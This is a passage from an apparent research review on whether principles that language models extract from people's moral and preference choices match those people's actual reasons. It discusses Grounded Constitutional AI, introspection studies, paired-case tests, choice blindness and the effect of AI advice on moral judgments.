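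Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity and order, four of the five models ranked the wrongs consistently, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Combining different people's answers can instead create inconsistency. If three people rank three wrongs from worst to least bad as ABC, BCA and CAB, each person is consistent, but a majority thinks A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A.

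These results don't show that people lack a moral ranking. Wasson and colleagues cite research that found human moral judgments are transitive, and they didn't let the language models reason before answering. The wrongs within a set also differed somewhat in severity, so even a stable ranking might reflect how bad the examples were rather than which principles they violated.

The weighted choice model also predicts how strong each preference is, so passing the test wouldn't be enough to justify it. The odds of choosing A over C should equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. If a woman chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time, she should choose A over C about 84 percent of the time. If she chooses it only 60 percent of the time, her choices still fit a ranking, but no fixed values in the logistic formula can reproduce them.

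### Weights or principles

Weights are most useful when considerations conflict. In the trolley example, the weighted model gives a definite number, five, for how many lives would justify using someone. A researcher can also use the model to find the new dilemma that would best test that number, such as one with a net gain of six lives.

Verbal principles are better than weights for discovering considerations that nobody listed. Estimating the weights on age, drinking and cancer could not reveal that a participant cares about who has waited longest, but a language model might identify this from her written comments. A principle can also state a condition, such as intention, without the researcher having to add a term for it in advance.

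The two can work together if a language model proposes the considerations, people's choices determine the weights, and a verbal summary expresses the weights in terms a person can judge. Wojtowicz and colleagues take the last step by showing people statements inferred from their choices. For the woman with the trolleys, such a statement might read "You would use one person as a means to save seven others, but not to save five."

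## Whether extracted principles match people's actual reasons

A weight or a principle can predict someone's choices without describing why she made them. Suppose a volunteer judges forty pairs of kidney patients and nearly always picks the one who has waited longer. A language model reads her choices and proposes "give the kidney to whoever has waited longest". She may have decided that way, but other explanations also fit her choices. Waiting time came first in each patient's description, so the order may have swayed her. While choosing, she thought that patients who had waited longer were in more danger, but a week later she tells a researcher that it is only fair to respect a queue. In this set of cases, the patients who had waited longer were also older, so she may have been responding to age.

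| What a principle could match | In the volunteer's case | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the judgment | the order of the description | choose the patient whose first-listed figure is higher |
| What she took as a reason | danger to the patient | choose the patient in more urgent need |
| What she says afterwards | respect for the queue | choose the patient who joined the list first |
| A feature that goes with the choice | age | choose the older patient |

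The causes of a choice and the reasons for it usually overlap. If concern about danger moved someone to choose a patient, the danger was both a cause of the choice and their reason for it. A person's actual reasons are the considerations that moved them in this way. The order of the description may also have influenced the choice, but the person would never offer it as a reason.

If all four features point to the same patient in every pair, the four principles get identical scores. If the features sometimes point to different patients, the scores can still be close. Suppose she chooses the more urgent patient nine times in ten, and the older patient is also the more urgent one in 95 percent of pairs. "Choose the older patient" will then predict her choice correctly 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the principle about urgency. Over sixty held-out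 pairs, that is a difference of two or three correct predictions.

The wrong principle can even score higher than the right one, because a model has to apply both and may apply the wrong one more accurately. The description states each patient's age, but the model has to infer urgency. If it misjudges which patient is more urgent in one pair out of ten, her real reason will predict only 82 percent of her choices (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

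### Starting from annotators' written reasons

One remedy is to ask people for their reasons and give their answers to the model, as Bell and colleagues do in Grounded Constitutional AI, a revision of Inverse Constitutional AI. In their "flurk in my glooben" example, the annotator's note suggests a principle about tone, while her choice alone might have suggested one about detail.

The comparison comes from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences between chatbot replies in writing. A language model rewrites each explanation as one or more general principles. The algorithm then groups and tests these much as Inverse Constitutional AI does, but it keeps a summary of the five most central principles in each group, not one picked at random. Each summary's score is

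correct votes / (relevant comparisons + 9).

Adding 9 to the number of comparisons in the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in all 10 of its comparisons scores 10/19, or about 0.53, while one that is right in 130 out of 200 scores 130/209, or about 0.62.

The algorithm therefore draws candidate principles from the annotators' reasons, but keeps those that best predict their choices. A principle based on a handful of explanations could be chosen over one based on hundreds if it predicted choices better. Counting how many annotators gave each reason would have identified the common reasons more directly.

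Five of the constitution's ten principles come from a different source. In the PRISM survey, people described the principles they wanted AI to follow, separately from any conversation with a chatbot. A model splits these statements into single principles, and the algorithm groups them in a way meant to keep different sets of values represented. Because there are no choices to predict, it ranks the groups by how similar their statements are. Bell and colleagues included these general statements because a chatbot's everyday replies seldom raise questions of safety or fairness, so choices between them seldom reveal people's views on those questions.

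Bell and colleagues showed 51 people this constitution alongside one from a rerun of Inverse Constitutional AI. Forty-one of them (80 percent) personally preferred the grounded constitution, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Forty-three people rated it higher on moral grounding, 2 rated the other constitution higher, and 6 rated them equal. The grounded constitution had a smaller lead on coherence and on whether a diverse community could accept it, and about a third of participants rated the two equal on each.

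This is good evidence that people liked the grounded constitution better, but it doesn't show that the written reasons were responsible. The rival's ten principles all came from HelpSteer2 choices and are nearly all about style, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and "Use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration". The grounded constitution also has principles about avoiding false or harmful information and acting impartially. Those probably came from PRISM, where 11.5 percent of statements mentioned fairness and 10.7 percent mentioned safety, compared with 0.7 and 2.5 percent of the explanations in HelpSteer2. When participants explained their preferences, all 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. To isolate the effect of reasons, both constitutions would have to take all ten principles from HelpSteer2 and use the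 same steps for grouping and summarising, with only one drawing on the explanations.

Another 50 people each rated six single principles, three from each constitution, without seeing either list as a whole. They showed no significant personal or governing preference between the two sets. On seven further measures, the only significant difference was that they rated the rival's principles slightly fairer (4.33 against 4.08 out of 5). Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts, but a simpler explanation may be enough. Hardly anyone objects to clear or accurate answers, so average personal agreement was around 4.5 out of 5 for both sets, and a reader has to see the whole list to notice that it never mentions harm.

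Bell and colleagues also trained a small chatbot model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. The two versions scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and social bias. But the researchers also read their replies to 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 37 percent of replies from the model trained on the rival constitution and 11 percent from the other. The safety principles could easily explain this difference too.

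These results do not show whether either constitution matches the annotators' reasons, because the annotators did not take part in the survey. Bell and colleagues believe the written explanations bring their constitution closer to the principles annotators used, though they accept that several constitutions could explain the same choices. They could test this belief by withholding some explanations during extraction and checking which constitution better matches the withheld ones.

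### Whether people know their reasons

That test would work only if annotators could say why they made their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

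They also describe an experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. As a hint, Maier casually set one cord moving, and people typically then thought to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third acknowledged the hint. Some participants had first seen a different hint, which Maier had found to be useless, and all of them credited that one.

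According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who explain a choice do not observe the process that produced it. They pick a cause that seems plausible, and they are right when the real cause is both plausible and easy to notice. Studies of bystanders support this account. People were less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses were present, but insisted that the others had made no difference. People who had not taken part also predicted no effect when the researchers described the experiments to them, so the participants' explanations were no more accurate than an outsider's guess.

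Like any outside observer, a language model that explains someone's choice has to infer a plausible cause. If its principle agrees with the annotator's own explanation, both may be right, or both may reflect common beliefs about why people prefer one reply to another. Researchers could test this by asking other people to guess the annotator's reasons from her choice alone. If the principle matches those guesses as well as it matches her explanation, its agreement with her explanation is weak evidence that it captured anything particular to her.

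Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own predictions of those influences were no better than the participants' reports. Critics replied that some experiments in this line of work had used unsuitable statistics, and that a reanalysis of one showed people did have access to their reasons. In moral cases, the main considerations are often plausible and hard to miss, so a woman who says she pulled the switch to save five people is probably right. She is much less likely to know whether the order of the cases or the wording of the story affected her.

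The reliability of people's stated reasons also depends on when they give them. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that reports are reliable when people say aloud what they are already attending to, and unreliable when they have to infer something they never attended to. An annotator who thinks aloud while comparing two replies is therefore more likely to report her reasons accurately than one who justifies her choice afterwards. One HelpSteer2 explanation discusses the replies under the headings "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", which suggests that the annotator may have been following a checklist rather than reporting her thoughts.

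### Which moral principles people can state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, measured how well people could state principles that fitted their own moral judgments. They studied three:

- Action: causing harm is worse than allowing it.
- Intention: harm that serves as a means is worse than harm that is a foreseen side effect.
- Contact: harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it.

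On a website, 332 people rated dilemmas from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The researchers then showed each person only pairs of cases on which that person's ratings fitted the principle, reminded them which case they had judged more acceptable, and asked why. The table shows the percentage of explanations of each kind, and an explanation could count as more than one.

| Explanation | Action | Intention | Contact |
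|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that accounted for the ratings | 81 | 32 | 60 |
| Named one that did not account for them | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5 | 22 | 4 |
| Denied any moral difference | 2 | 17 | 13 |
| Claimed a mistake or added facts to the story | 10 | 29 | 32 |

People could usually explain why they judged actions more harshly than omissions, but fewer than a third of their explanations accounted for the effect of intention. These figures may overstate how well the general public can explain its judgments, since a quarter of participants had some formal education in moral philosophy and everyone could compare the two cases directly. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar mismatch for the intention principle in a large online sample. The two studies share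 authors, so this is only partly independent support.

An extracted principle can therefore describe how people judge even if it doesn't match the reasons they give. A model that inferred "no using" from the ratings might have found a real principle that most participants couldn't put into words, but the principle would look like an error if researchers checked it against the written explanations. A model that worked from the explanations, like the one in Grounded Constitutional AI, might never propose it.

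Stating a principle doesn't prove that someone used it, either. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have come up with the action principle only when they had to justify their answers. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the differences between acting and not acting, and between means and side effects, also affect people's non-moral understanding of events, and they present evidence that these effects help produce the moral judgments. For example, a woman might condemn a man who pushes someone because she sees him as causing the death more directly. "No using" could then fit her verdicts even though she held no moral view about using people.

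In a set of interviews, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues went further and tried to show that people keep some moral judgments without having any reasons for them. In one story, written so that nobody comes to harm, adult siblings Julie and Mark decide to have protected sex while on holiday. At first 80 percent of participants said it was not OK. After the interviewer challenged each reason they gave, 68 percent still said so. Haidt and colleagues used the term "moral dumbfounding" for holding to a judgment without being able to support it.

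*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) challenged this interpretation. Participants may not have believed that the siblings would come to no harm. If so, the risk of harm was a reason for their disapproval. Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no supporting reasons and found 14, only three of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be much rarer than the original interviews suggested.

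The dispute is not entirely settled. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of online teaching notes, Haidt and a colleague found that giving people a distracting task made dumbfounding more common but did not change their judgments. This would suggest that people need full attention to justify such a judgment but not to make it. That experiment was never fully published, though a 2023 study adds evidence for the effect of distraction.

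The reply by Royzman and colleagues also points to a way that extraction can go wrong. A language model reads the story as written, so if the story says that nobody comes to harm, the model may rule out harm as an explanation and propose "incest is wrong in itself". But a participant who didn't believe the story could have reached the same verdict by following "don't risk serious harm".

### Changing one feature at a time

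A researcher can test a principle without relying on what people say by comparing verdicts on two cases that differ only in the feature it names, as Rachels did with killing and letting die. Cushman and colleagues used 18 such pairs to establish their three principles before they asked for any explanations. In their version of the trapdoor case, Evan pulls a lever to drop a man in front of a runaway boxcar. Three other cases each change one thing:

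| Changed case | What differs from Evan's case | Average difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Frank pushes the man | contact | 1.07 lower |
| Dennis diverts the boxcar, and the man's fall is only a side effect | intention | 0.50 higher |
| Jeff does nothing to stop the man falling | action | 0.70 higher |

Seventeen of the 18 pairs showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. The exception was a contact pair with a difference of only 0.10.

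The same test would help with an extracted principle. In the "flurk" comparison, someone could rewrite the short reply in a friendlier tone without making it longer. If the annotator then liked the two replies equally, that would be fairly strong evidence for her stated reason. If she still preferred the long one, detail might be a better explanation. A person should first check that the rewrite changed only the tone, because a friendlier reply may also be clearer or sound more willing to help.

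A few pairs can be quite informative about an individual. Suppose a woman departs from her stable view at random one time in ten, and a researcher predicts that she will condemn the case with the feature and permit the one without it. If the feature makes that difference, she will answer as predicted with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the feature doesn't matter and she thinks both acts are permissible, she will answer that way only by mistake, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The predicted answers are therefore nine times as likely if the feature matters, and 81 times as likely across two independent pairs. On a close call where she departs from her view three times in ten, the ratio for one pair drops to 0.49/0.21, or about 2.3.

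Group averages are a poor substitute for testing individuals. In the pair with Evan and Dennis, the average difference was half a point and the standard deviation was 1.68, so many participants must have seen no difference or the opposite one. For them, "no using" would have been the wrong principle.

Comparing a pair of cases can also fail to reveal a feature that matters only in combination with another, as Kagan's objection to simple sums implies. This is one reason to test a principle in several settings, and Cushman and colleagues tested each of their principles with six pairs. The number of cases each person judges may also matter, because someone who sees many similar cases may start to apply a rule more consistently. Cushman and colleagues had every participant judge both cases in every pair, and all six intention pairs showed an effect. Greene and colleagues gave each person a single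 case and found no clear effect of intention without personal force.

A successful paired test shows that a feature affects a person's verdict, but not that the person regards it as a reason. Moving a pair of stockings to the right would change which pair people chose, but nobody would accept "buy the stockings on the right" as their reason. Similarly, many of Cushman and colleagues' participants could identify physical contact as the difference between two cases but were reluctant to say it was morally important.

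No study of principle extraction appears to have run this test on principles that a language model proposed. In the closest work, on the Moral Machine, Agrawal and colleagues ran new experiments to test patterns from a statistical model, but they named the patterns themselves.

### Asking people while they judge

Researchers must know which distinctions to test before they can design paired tests, and interviews can suggest them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 Americans as they chose between kidney patients. Participants first discussed which features of a patient should count, then judged three pairs, explaining each choice as they made it. They often cared about the same feature for different reasons. The invented cases in the last column below show how a researcher could tell those reasons apart.

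| Feature | Reasons that participants gave | A case that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the waiting list | urgent need; years of suffering on dialysis; fairness to those who have waited | a patient who joined the list early but has stayed fairly healthy |
| Past smoking or drinking | it predicts poor care of the new kidney; the patient is partly to blame for the illness | a patient who drank heavily but stopped ten years ago |
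| Dependents | more people benefit; young children may lose a parent | a patient who supports two elderly relatives |

A model that estimated only a weight on waiting time would not distinguish participants who cared about urgency from those who cared about fairness. The principle "Favour patients who have waited longer" would predict both groups' choices well, except in cases like the one in the table. Some participants counted waiting time only once it reached 5 to 10 years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live that long on average.

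Four of the 20 interview participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were discussing it. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, but changed position when considering a difficult pair because the hours now seemed to indicate the patient's quality of life. A principle extracted from the final choice would therefore treat working hours as relevant, unlike one based on the earlier discussion.

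Some choices had hardly any principle behind them. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life and a patient who had no dependents and would gain 20. The participant described being "in a spot of indecisiveness" and chose the patient who would gain more years. Another participant thought the advantages in the same pair cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer. Six participants expressed doubts about their judgments, and some said that more information might change them. A dataset of choices alone would not show how firm each answer was.

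The researchers learned less from participants' general descriptions of their method afterwards than from what they had said while making the choices, as one would expect from Ericsson's argument. The interviewers showed participants five possible strategies, such as following intuition or giving each feature a weight. Many chose weighting as the best match, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Several also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

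Explaining a choice in an interview can change it, as the four participants who revised their views show. The interviewers also asked people to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and recommending rules for future patients, which may have encouraged reasons that sound good in public. The researchers acknowledge that they could not detect influences that people did not mention. For example, the interview would not reveal whether the order of the features swayed someone, but a paired test that changed the order might.

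The two methods therefore work well together. An interviewer could ask the kidney volunteer what she is thinking as she chooses, and a language model could extract a principle from her choices without seeing the transcript. If the extracted principle is about waiting time but she keeps talking about danger, the researcher can include in her next choice a patient who has waited for years but is in no immediate danger. Her decision would be evidence about which account is right.

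### Data that pair verdicts with reasons

People already explain their moral verdicts online, so researchers can study their stated reasons without paying for thousands of interviews. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, built from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma, and each verdict comes with a written rationale.

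Russo and colleagues had chatbots write rationales about the same dilemmas, then used a language model to identify the values in both the chatbots' rationales and people's. They sorted 3,783 different expressions into 60 values, including honesty, autonomy and care. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all mentions in the chatbots' rationales, but 35.2 percent in people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the chatbots' mentions, compared with 5.5 percent of people's.

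This suggests a bias that could affect extraction. When a language model proposes reasons for a moral verdict, it may repeat the same few and overlook less common ones, such as communication or the welfare of a child. The chatbots in this study were justifying their own verdicts, so the bias may be weaker when a model explains someone else's. But if an extracted constitution emphasises autonomy, it would be sensible to check whether the people who gave the verdicts mentioned it.

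Russo and colleagues also gave chatbots values sampled from people's rationales about the same kind of topic. The average gap between the share of people and the share of chatbot answers that called an act acceptable fell from 22 to 8 percentage points. Using six broad moral categories from a psychological theory instead brought no improvement, so the more specific values seem to have provided useful information. However, the values came from rationales across the whole dataset, apparently including those for the test dilemmas. The measure also compares only proportions, so a chatbot could call an act acceptable as often as people do but for quite different reasons.

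Nobody appears to have used the dataset to test extracted principles, but it would suit the purpose. Researchers could give a model the dilemmas and verdicts, hide the rationales, and ask for the principle behind each side of a disagreement. They could then compare how often the consideration it names appears in the rationales on each side. A model that named autonomy every time would do poorly, because both sides mention it. The researchers should also ask a model to guess each side's reasons from the dilemma alone, to see how much the pattern of verdicts adds.

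Even a good result would show only that the model had identified the reasons people give in public. The commenters were writing for an audience, and some may have looked for an argument after making up their minds. They also judged the original posts, whereas the dataset contains shorter retellings by a language model. If a commenter condemned someone for a remark that the retelling leaves out, no method could recover that reason from the dataset. Russo and colleagues kept only the 7.2 percent of posts whose retellings a model never recognised as coming from the forum, so the remaining dilemmas may not be typical.

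A smaller study could avoid several of these problems by asking a hundred people to think aloud while judging thirty dilemmas each. A model would extract a principle from twenty of each person's verdicts, and the researchers would compare it with the recording of what that person said. The other ten dilemmas would form five pairs, and the two dilemmas in each pair would differ only in the feature the principle names. The researchers would probably find some principles that people mentioned but that did not affect their verdicts, and others that affected their verdicts even though they never mentioned them.

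## What happens when people are shown principles inferred from their choices

A researcher can also show a person the principle that a model extracted from her verdicts and ask whether she holds it. Suppose the woman in the trolley example reads "no using". She might recognise it as something she already believed. She might correct it, perhaps adding that pulling a lever is different from pushing. Or she might accept it because it sounds right, and then condemn dropping the man through the trapdoor, which she would otherwise have allowed. She ends up with a principle she agrees with in all three cases, but the model had described her correctly only in the first.

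### Turning choices into statements people can correct

Wojtowicz and colleagues built a system that lets people correct its inferences as they make choices. A language model first looks for considerations that might matter. For moral dilemmas, it read 100 pairs of actions from a collection of everyday dilemmas and listed five reasons for choosing each action, 1,000 in all. It merged these into about 50 themes, then condensed those into named dimensions. The researchers kept the ten that varied most across the actions: moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and preference for structure.

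The model produced the dimensions before any participant made a choice, so they reflect reasons it predicted people would have. A consideration that rarely distinguishes one action from another is likely to be left out, even if someone cares about it a great deal. The ten dimensions do not include using people as means.

The next step measures how much of each quality an action has. The model compares pairs of actions on one dimension at a time, judging for instance which is more private, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into scores. Each action also has an embedding of 4,096 numbers. For each dimension k, the researchers find the direction vₖ among those numbers that best predicts the scores. When a participant chooses action a over action b, the projection

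uₖ = vₖ · (φ(a) − φ(b))

estimates how much more of quality k the chosen action has, where φ is the embedding. Each choice now involves ten numbers instead of 4,096, so the logistic choice model has only ten weights to estimate.

After each choice, the system picks the three dimensions on which the two actions differ most and turns each projection into a statement, such as "You value Tradition Adherence". The verb, which stands for a number, can be "downplay", "underweight", "are neutral about", "value" or "prioritize". In one version of the experiment participants could only affirm or remove a statement, while in the other they could change the verb.

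Suppose these verbs stand for −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and privacy comes up after four of a man's choices, with proposed values of 2, 1, −1 and 2. If he affirms all four, the average is 1. If he removes the −1, it counts as zero and the average rises to 1.25. In the other version, he could change "underweight" (−1) to "value" (1), which would raise the average to 1.5.

The ten averages, rescaled to match the size of the weights estimated from choices alone, form a prior θ̄. The final weights θ minimise

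−Σ log P(choice | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first term rewards weights that make the person's choices probable, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards the person's corrections. A larger μ gives the corrections more influence.

### What the corrections added

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and tested the system on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices between actions, judging which was more ethical or understandable, or between films, picking which they would rather watch right now. The researchers randomly assigned people to give no feedback, to affirm or remove the system's inferences, or to re-rate them. People who had given feedback then compared two summaries of their preferences, one from a model that used their corrections and one from a model that ignored them.

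The accuracy test predicted each of a person's choices from their other choices. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. "Tuned" settings are values of λ and μ chosen afterwards using other participants' data, while "live" settings produced the summaries people saw. The last column gives the average preference for the corrected summary on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour it.

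| Comparison | Accuracy, tuned | Accuracy, live | Preference for corrected summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +7.3 | not tested |
| Dilemmas: affirming or removing | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas: re-rating | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films: named dimensions instead of random ones | +6.8 | +4.6 | not tested |
| Films: affirming or removing | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
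| Films: re-rating | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

The largest gain came from the dimensions themselves. The model predicted moral choices 8.1 points more accurately with the ten named dimensions than with ten random directions in the embedding space, or between one and two more correct predictions in every 20. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also predicted moral choices better than the ten directions that capture the most variation between actions, and predicted film choices about as well. Giving the dimensions readable names therefore didn't reduce accuracy.

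Affirming or removing inferences added another 4.5 points on dilemmas, or almost one more correct choice in 20, and re-rating them added 2.3. The corrections helped most after only a few choices, and predictions with and without corrections converged as choices accumulated.

Some of the 4.5 points might not come from people's self-knowledge. The proposed statements come from a person's own choices, so even someone who clicked "affirm" every time without reading would create a prior that might improve the estimate. Wojtowicz and colleagues could check this by automatically affirming every inference for the people who gave no feedback. The paper also doesn't specify whether a test that leaves out a choice also excludes the feedback on it. If the feedback stays in, the prior would contain part of the answer. Neither problem produced a gain when people affirmed inferences about films, which is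 some reason to think the gain on dilemmas was real.

Simulations suggest that people's corrections were less informative than they could have been. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated participants who cared about two or three of the ten dimensions and reported this with occasional errors. On dilemmas, with the settings used in the live experiment, re-rating added 5.7 points for simulated participants and 1.1 for real ones, and the gain for real participants was not statistically significant. Real people may misjudge how much the dimensions affect their choices, or they may care about things the dimensions leave out.

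### When people prefer a summary that predicts no better

Film viewers who affirmed or removed inferences clearly preferred the corrected summary, although their corrections did not improve predictions (−0.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero). At the live settings, which produced the summaries that viewers judged, neither kind of correction significantly improved predictions about films, yet both film groups preferred the corrected summaries by more than either dilemma group did.

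A researcher measuring only endorsement would have concluded that corrections improved the model in all four groups, most of all for films. Any test that asks people whether an extracted principle is theirs could mislead in the same way. Someone who has just told the system that he loves suspense will probably prefer a summary that puts suspense first. His preference shows that the summary, which he helped write, matches how he described himself.

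He may still be right about himself. Participants chose what to watch "right now", so a man who loves suspense might have picked comedies because he was tired. His summary could describe his general taste better than his 20 choices did. If so, his endorsement would be more trustworthy for some purposes, but researchers would need his choices from other evenings to find out.

Participants also gave higher ratings to the corrected model's predictions about new pairs. This is closer to a test of accuracy, but participants saw the predicted option without first choosing for themselves, so someone with no strong preference could easily have gone along with it. Each person also rated only one prediction from each model.

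These experiments are about dimensions, which are much less specific than moral principles. "You prioritize moral integrity" doesn't imply that any particular act is wrong, or that integrity matters more than social harmony when the two conflict, so the woman could accept it whatever she thought about the trapdoor. "No using" gives her more to disagree with, because it implies a particular answer in a case she can imagine.

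### Descriptions that fit almost everyone

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes the Forer effect, or Barnum effect, as people's tendency to accept vague and general descriptions of personality as uniquely true of themselves. Hardly anyone, for example, would deny valuing moral integrity. Bertram Forer published a well-known study of the effect in 1949. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) connects it with people's willingness to accept positive feedback about themselves.

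Attributing the description to an AI doesn't seem to make people suspicious. In an experiment in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants read fictitious predictions about their own behaviour that supposedly came from an AI, astrology or a personality test. They generally found all three kinds convincing, and rated them as slightly more personal than valid.

A person's acceptance of a vague principle is therefore weak evidence that it correctly describes their choices. Suppose 95 percent of people accept "you value fairness" when fairness drives their verdicts, and 80 percent accept it when it doesn't. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the description is right by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. For a more specific principle, such as "never use a person as a means, even by pulling a lever", the figures might be 80 and 20 percent, and acceptance would multiply the odds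 by 4.

People may also reject an accurate principle because it is unflattering. Many of Cushman and colleagues' participants were reluctant to treat physical contact as morally relevant, so the woman might reject "no hands" and choose a principle that sounded nobler.

Asking people to choose between two specific descriptions is a stricter test than asking them to accept one. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion about their daily lives over several weeks. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-question values survey. Participants also took the survey themselves, and later compared charts of the two sets of answers without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own answers. Yet 13 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values, so people can believe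 this and still prefer a description based on their own answers to one a model inferred.

The model overestimated how much participants valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Russo and colleagues found a similar emphasis on autonomy when chatbots explained their own verdicts on moral dilemmas. Yun and colleagues didn't include charts based on other people's chats, so we can't tell how many participants would have accepted a stranger's values as their own.

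Other recent tools also show users information about themselves, but of different kinds. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype in which a user has a structured disagreement with a chatbot. Other language models then summarise where the two agreed and differed, what kinds of moral reasoning were involved, and how far the user acknowledged uncertainty. Some chatbots have a page where users can read and delete stored memories about themselves. According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), earlier research found that people were often surprised by similar pages showing their advertising and social-media profiles, and that some used the pages to change those profiles. These tools show users values, a review of an argument or personal facts. A tool that showed users a moral principle would also need to show which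 verdicts it came from and what it implies in new cases, so that they could check something specific.

### Defending a view one did not hold

People can also accept a moral position that contradicts what they said a few minutes earlier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9, then to read out and explain some of their answers. By then, a slip of paper with the original wording of two statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, leaving reversed versions in their place. For example, someone who had agreed that an act can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now saw her rating beside the claim that such an act is not permissible.

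People missed just over half of the reversals, and 69 percent of participants missed at least one of their two. Fifty-three percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who judged the transcripts without knowing the original answers. The missed reversals moved a person's answer by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and people missed about a third of the reversals even when they had originally chosen 1 or 9.

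Half of the participants had rated general principles, which are close to what an extraction method would return, and the other half had rated current issues such as government surveillance. While reading, people noticed somewhat fewer reversals of principles than of current issues, because politically active participants were better at spotting changes to the issues. Believing that they held strong moral opinions did not affect how many reversals participants noticed.

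*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found the same phenomenon, called choice blindness, in comparisons of chatbot replies. Fifty participants chose the better reply in a series of pairs and explained each choice. Four times, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91 percent of these swaps. One participant chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The page showed only one reply, so participants couldn't compare the two again, and 40 percent showed some sign of awareness during the study. Even so, after most swaps participants gave an explanation that a researcher could have mistaken for a reason.

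These experiments probably exaggerate how readily someone would accept a wrong principle. Hall and colleagues' participants saw what looked like their own answers on paper, and Wu's participants read that they had selected the reply, so neither group had an obvious reason to doubt the record. An extracted principle is openly a guess, and a tool's designers can invite people to reject it. But the results show that a fluent defence of a principle is poor evidence that the person held it before she read it. If the woman explains well why people must never be used as means, she may be working out the argument for the first time.

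Accepting a swapped answer can also affect what people choose next. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that immediately after a choice, people can show more preference for the option they rejected if the experimenter gave it to them anyway. Wu also cites experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and reversing their political attitudes without their noticing shifted how they intended to vote.

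### Advice with and without an argument

Advice can change people's moral judgments even when it comes without an argument. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people the footbridge case along with advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT wrote the advice, but the researchers attributed it to a moral advisor in half the conditions. They also removed the supporting argument in half the conditions. The table shows the percentage of people who then said that pushing the man was right.

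| Source of the advice | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77 | 23 |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78 | 19 |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points in people's verdicts. People found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but the argument made no significant difference to their verdicts. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is uncomfortable and that any advice offers a way out. If so, people may follow advice first and find it plausible afterwards.

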